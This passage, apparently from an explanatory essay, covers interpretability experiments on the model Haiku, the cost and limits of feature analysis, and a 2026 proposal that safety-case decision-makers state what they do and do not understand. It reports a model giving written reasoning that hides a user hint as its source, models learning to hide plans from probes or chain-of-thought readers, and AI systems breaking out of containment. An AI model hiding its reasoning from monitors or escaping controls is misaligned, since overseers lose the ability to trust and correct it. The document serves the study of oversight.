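4 ÷ 5 = 0.8

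The cosine is about 0.76 if the angle is in radians and 0.92 if it is in degrees. When the researchers replaced the cosine with the square root of 0.64, which is 0.8, the features showed Haiku computing the root and then multiplying. Its written steps were much the same in both cases. A reader with a calculator could have found that the cosine was wrong, but not that it came from the user's hint.

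Researchers can test such an explanation by interfering with the model. Haiku correctly named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. When Lindsey's team replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered Sacramento. The researchers would have had no reason to expect that answer if they had misunderstood what those features did.

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the questions they tried. Even in those cases, it captured only a fraction of the model's computation. A person needed a few hours to analyse a prompt of a few dozen words. At three hours for every 50 words, a chain of thought of 10,000 words would take 600 hours. These figures date from early 2025 and concern a small model, so they are a poor guide to how long the analysis would take today, but the strongest models now do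 far more computation on each question.

People also have to recognise what a feature stands for. They can label one that responds to Texas, but if a stronger system relied on a distinction that no human makes, they might see exactly when the feature for it was active and still not know what it meant. Training a model until a probe stops flagging it might also teach the model to hide from the probe, just as grading chains of thought might teach it to hide its plans from readers. OpenAI is investigating methods based on internal activity as an alternative to reading chains of thought, but says it is uncertain whether its efforts will be enough to keep its models monitorable.

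### Stating what people don't understand

Developers still have to decide whether to release systems that they only partly understand. Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* (2026) opens with a section titled "Intellect we don't fully understand". Developers can justify a release with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) concluded that safety cases could not rest on reading a model's reasoning without significant technical advances.

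A good safety case used to be evidence that the people who wrote it understood the system. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, a paper from August, warn that this is becoming less true, because people now work under more time pressure and AI systems can produce documents that hang together without anyone understanding them. They propose that whoever makes the decision should also state what they understand, under four headings:

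- the argument that the system is safe
- the system itself and the setting it will work in
- the decision and what follows if it is wrong
- the reasons for considering this decision and not some alternative

The decision-maker should be able to trace each line of reasoning, explain it in their own words, predict what would change if the facts changed, challenge it and revise it. They may rely on someone else's understanding if they say where they do so and why that person deserves their trust. Possible tests include defending the safety case without AI help and finding the flaw in a plausible argument that an AI system wrote.

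In the statement, the decision-maker also lists what they don't understand, and says for each item how well they grasp it and whether the decision depends on it. The engineer at the dam could write that she can't follow the AI system's pressure forecast but can check it against the gauges before she opens the gates. If she were deciding whether to let the system operate the gates by itself, she would have to write that she doesn't know the system's goal and that her decision depends on it. Barrett and colleagues would then have her find out what the goal is, justify relying on someone who knows, or not make the decision.

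A team of four, with two advisers, tried the method for 12 weeks on a fictional robot maker that wanted an AI agent to write its code. They couldn't justify using the agent as first planned, so they added safeguards to the design and narrowed the decision to whether the company should pay for further controls and evidence. Writing the personal statements made team members admit to gaps in their understanding of a safety case they had built themselves. Nobody has taken the tests of understanding that the team designed, so it isn't known whether a person who passed would make better decisions. It is also unclear how a chief executive could justify trusting a technical director who trusts a head of research who trusts the safety engineers.

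Barrett and colleagues add that it may be useful to know when people can't understand a very advanced AI system. They doubt that people can always be confident in their understanding, since a neural network is hard to inspect and may behave deceptively. People also can't rely entirely on understanding the controls around the system, because AI systems have already broken out of environments meant to contain them. If an engineer has recorded that nobody can tell what the system is aiming at, that is a specific reason to keep the gates under human control, even if the system's advice has always been right.
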